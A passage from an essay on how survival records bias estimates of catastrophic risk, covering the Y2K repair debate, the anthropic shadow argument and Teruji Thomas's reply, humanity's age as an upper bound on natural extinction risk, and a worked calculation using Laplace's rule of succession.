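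Defenders of the repairs reply that the unprepared benefited from other people's work. According to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, software companies sent their fixes worldwide, including to countries such as South Korea and Russia that had done little themselves. Martyn Thomas adds that early repair work produced tools that cut the cost from a dollar or two per line of code to a few cents, so latecomers could catch up quickly. Italy had also done more than its reputation suggested. Thomas quotes figures that put its 1999 spending on the bug at about $97 per telephone line, roughly half the American rate.

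Quiggin replied by asking why Australia had spent an estimated A$12 billion if countries could safely rely on fixes developed elsewhere. He also thought this defence contradicted the original warnings, which had said that engineers must check vast numbers of devices one by one.

Both sides are probably right, but about different machines. The U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) judged that the roughly $100 billion spent in the United States had been necessary. It also reported that experts had expected 2 to 3 per cent of the chips built into equipment to fail, but that later tests put the figure at 0.001 per cent. Checking fax machines and microwave ovens therefore achieved very little, while repairs to payment systems, hospital software and reactor computers prevented failures that testers had seen. Martyn Thomas, who led the consulting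 firm Deloitte's international work on the bug, admits that consultants and suppliers exaggerated the threat, partly to sell their services.

Nobody can now say how large the prevented disaster would have been. The Senate committee expected that nobody would ever know the full extent of the problems, because companies and countries had no incentive to report faults they could quietly fix. In *Y2K*, a post for the 25th anniversary, Quiggin writes that hardly anyone has changed their mind and that researchers have published almost no serious evaluation of the problem or the response.

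The dispute shows that people can overcount successes as well as overlook them. Quiggin pointed out that a manager who recommended waiting risked being blamed for any failure, while one who recommended an expensive programme could credit it if nothing went wrong. Any estimate of how many disasters people have prevented has to allow for both errors.

### Extinctions that nobody could record

The selection effect that Bostrom described hides the worst outcomes, because nobody would be left to record human extinction. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) tries to calculate how far this distorts estimates of risk.

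In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has an even chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like the earth, about 500 have an eruption in that period, and people survive on 50 of them. People also survive on the 500 planets without one. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. Inhabitants who estimated the risk from this frequency would put it at about 9 per cent instead of 50 per cent, which is too low by a factor of 5.5.

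The error grows as the event gets deadlier. If an eruption always killed everyone, no inhabited planet would have one in its history, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues use the term "anthropic shadow" for the range of events that observers could not find in their own past. They think it affects estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and very strong solar flares when scientists base them on traces left on the earth. Astronomers can avoid much of the problem with asteroids by counting the ones now in the sky.

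The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the shadow makes no difference. He imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the earth's geology and would still be there to notice if people on the earth had died out. She finds that they have survived for a very long time, and reasonably concludes that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on the earth, has the same geological evidence. Thomas sees no reason for Jack to reach a different conclusion merely because he could not have observed his own species' extinction.

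On this view, Ćirković and colleagues overlooked how much can be inferred from survival. The following example, which is not Thomas's, shows how the two effects combine. Suppose half of all planets are risky, with a 1 in 2 chance of an eruption per period, and half are calm, with a 1 in 11 chance. As before, people have a 1 in 10 chance of surviving any eruption. After eleven periods, geologists on one inhabited planet find a single eruption in its past.

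| | Risky planet | Calm planet |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that people survive all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance of exactly one past eruption, if they survive | 39% | 10% |
| Chance of both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

Among inhabited planets, risky ones are about four times as likely as calm ones to have a history with one eruption, which is the effect that worries Ćirković and colleagues. But risky planets are about 280 times less likely to still be inhabited. Together, these facts make the geologists about 70 times as likely to be on a calm planet as on a risky one. On a calm planet, the true risk matches the frequency they observed.

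Thomas acknowledges that his conclusion depends on how people should treat their own existence as evidence, which philosophers dispute. Someone who takes it as given that observers exist and asks only what their history would look like will use the second row of the table and still see a shadow. Thomas's approach seems more natural because it uses all of Jack's evidence.

### What humanity's age can show

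The shadow matters less in practice than this disagreement suggests. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, reasoned from humanity's age, as Bostrom had, but calculated a limit on the risk from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has discovered. If the yearly rate of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving for t years is:

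e^(−μt)

If the risk of human extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had roughly a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, or about 1 in 870 per century, the chance would be 10 per cent, so the true risk is probably below that too. Early humans of the genus *Homo* appeared about two million years ago, and counting from then lowers this second limit to 1 in 870,000 a year.

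Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the selection effect could undermine these limits. Suppose a species must reach some further stage, such as language or science, before its members can study their past. If extinction were very likely, the few species that reached that stage would mostly have done so early, and would have a short history to look back on. A long history is therefore still evidence of a low extinction risk. In the simplest version of their model, accounting for the selection effect raises the limits by less than a factor of two, however slowly that stage tends to arrive.

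The bias becomes severe only if the stage takes an almost fixed time close to 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. They also checked their limits against the fossil record, in which *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years and typical mammals die out at rates well below the limits. Thomas thinks the correction for observers is unnecessary, but he accepts the basic calculation, so both sides agree that the natural risk is low.

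As Bostrom also argued, these limits do not apply to new technology, because they cover only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over human history. The 81 years without a nuclear war rule out only average risks above about 3.6 per cent a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate the difference with Kennedy's estimate that the chance of war in 1962 was at least one in three. If only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year would have been about 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural causes combined.

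Some natural dangers have also changed. A new disease can now travel by plane, so humanity's long history of surviving disease is weaker evidence than it used to be, though it still has some value. Anyone who claims that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year would need to explain how modern conditions have made disease at least 14 times as dangerous as the most cautious limit allows.

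### What ten survived disasters would prove

A small calculation shows how both selection effects bear on the argument from survival. It uses a rule proposed by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace for estimating a probability from a short record. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the estimated chance that it will happen next time is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 prevent the rule from treating something as impossible just because it has not happened yet.

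In the formula p = c × g × e, the factor *c* is the chance that a danger gets past prevention. Write *f* for g × e, the chance that a disaster, once begun, goes on to kill everyone. Suppose a historian lists ten disasters and no extinctions. Laplace's rule gives:

f = (0 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 1/12

The historian cannot estimate *c* from this list, because it contains only dangers that got past prevention. If there were no other dangers, all ten became disasters and *c* is 11/12. But if people quietly prevented another ninety, only ten in a hundred became disasters and *c* is 11/102. The chance of surviving the next danger is 1 − c × f.

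| | c | Survival if the next danger resembles past ones (f = 1/12) | Survival if nobody could survive the disaster (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten dangers, none prevented | 11/12 | 92% | 8% |
| A hundred dangers, ninety prevented | 11/102 | 99% | 89% |

For a danger like the past ones, the prevented disasters hardly matter, because humanity usually survives such disasters even when prevention fails. For a danger that would kill everyone, the ninety prevented disasters missing from the record make the difference between near-certain extinction and a good chance of survival. The history of recovery can't help us choose between an 8 and an 89 per cent chance of survival, because both rows contain the same ten disasters and recoveries.

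This counts against both optimists who cite recoveries as evidence about an extinction-level danger and critics who conclude from the same list that people never prevent anything. Even at the better figure, humanity would have only about a one in three chance of getting past ten unsurvivable dangers in a row.

The calculation depends on several assumptions. Laplace's rule first treats every possible value of the unknown probability as equally likely, and this assumption has a large effect when the record is short. With a hundred disasters and no extinctions, *f* would fall from 1/12 to 1/102. If Ćirković and colleagues are right about the anthropic shadow, 1/12 may be too low, since an extinction could never have appeared on the list.

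The estimate also assumes that all ninety prevented dangers were real. If half of them were false alarms, *c* would rise to 11/57, and the chance of preventing the next unsurvivable danger would fall from 89 to 81 per cent. Historians would have to settle many disputes like the one over the Year 2000 bug to know which figure to use.

The rule also assumes that the dangers are similar and independent, so each has the same chance of getting past prevention and one failure does not make another more likely. Real dangers differ a great deal. No plane crash could have spread around the world, so we learn almost nothing about *f* for an engineered plague from having survived hundreds of crashes. One danger can also lead to another, as when a war helps an epidemic spread.

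The most doubtful assumption is that people would be as good at preventing an extinction-level danger as they were at preventing the others. They might do better, because the stakes would be higher and more people might agree to make sacrifices, or worse, because much of their skill at prevention came from earlier failures and they would have no failure of this kind to study. If prevention failed twice as often as it had in the hundred earlier cases, the chance of survival would be 78 per cent instead of 89.
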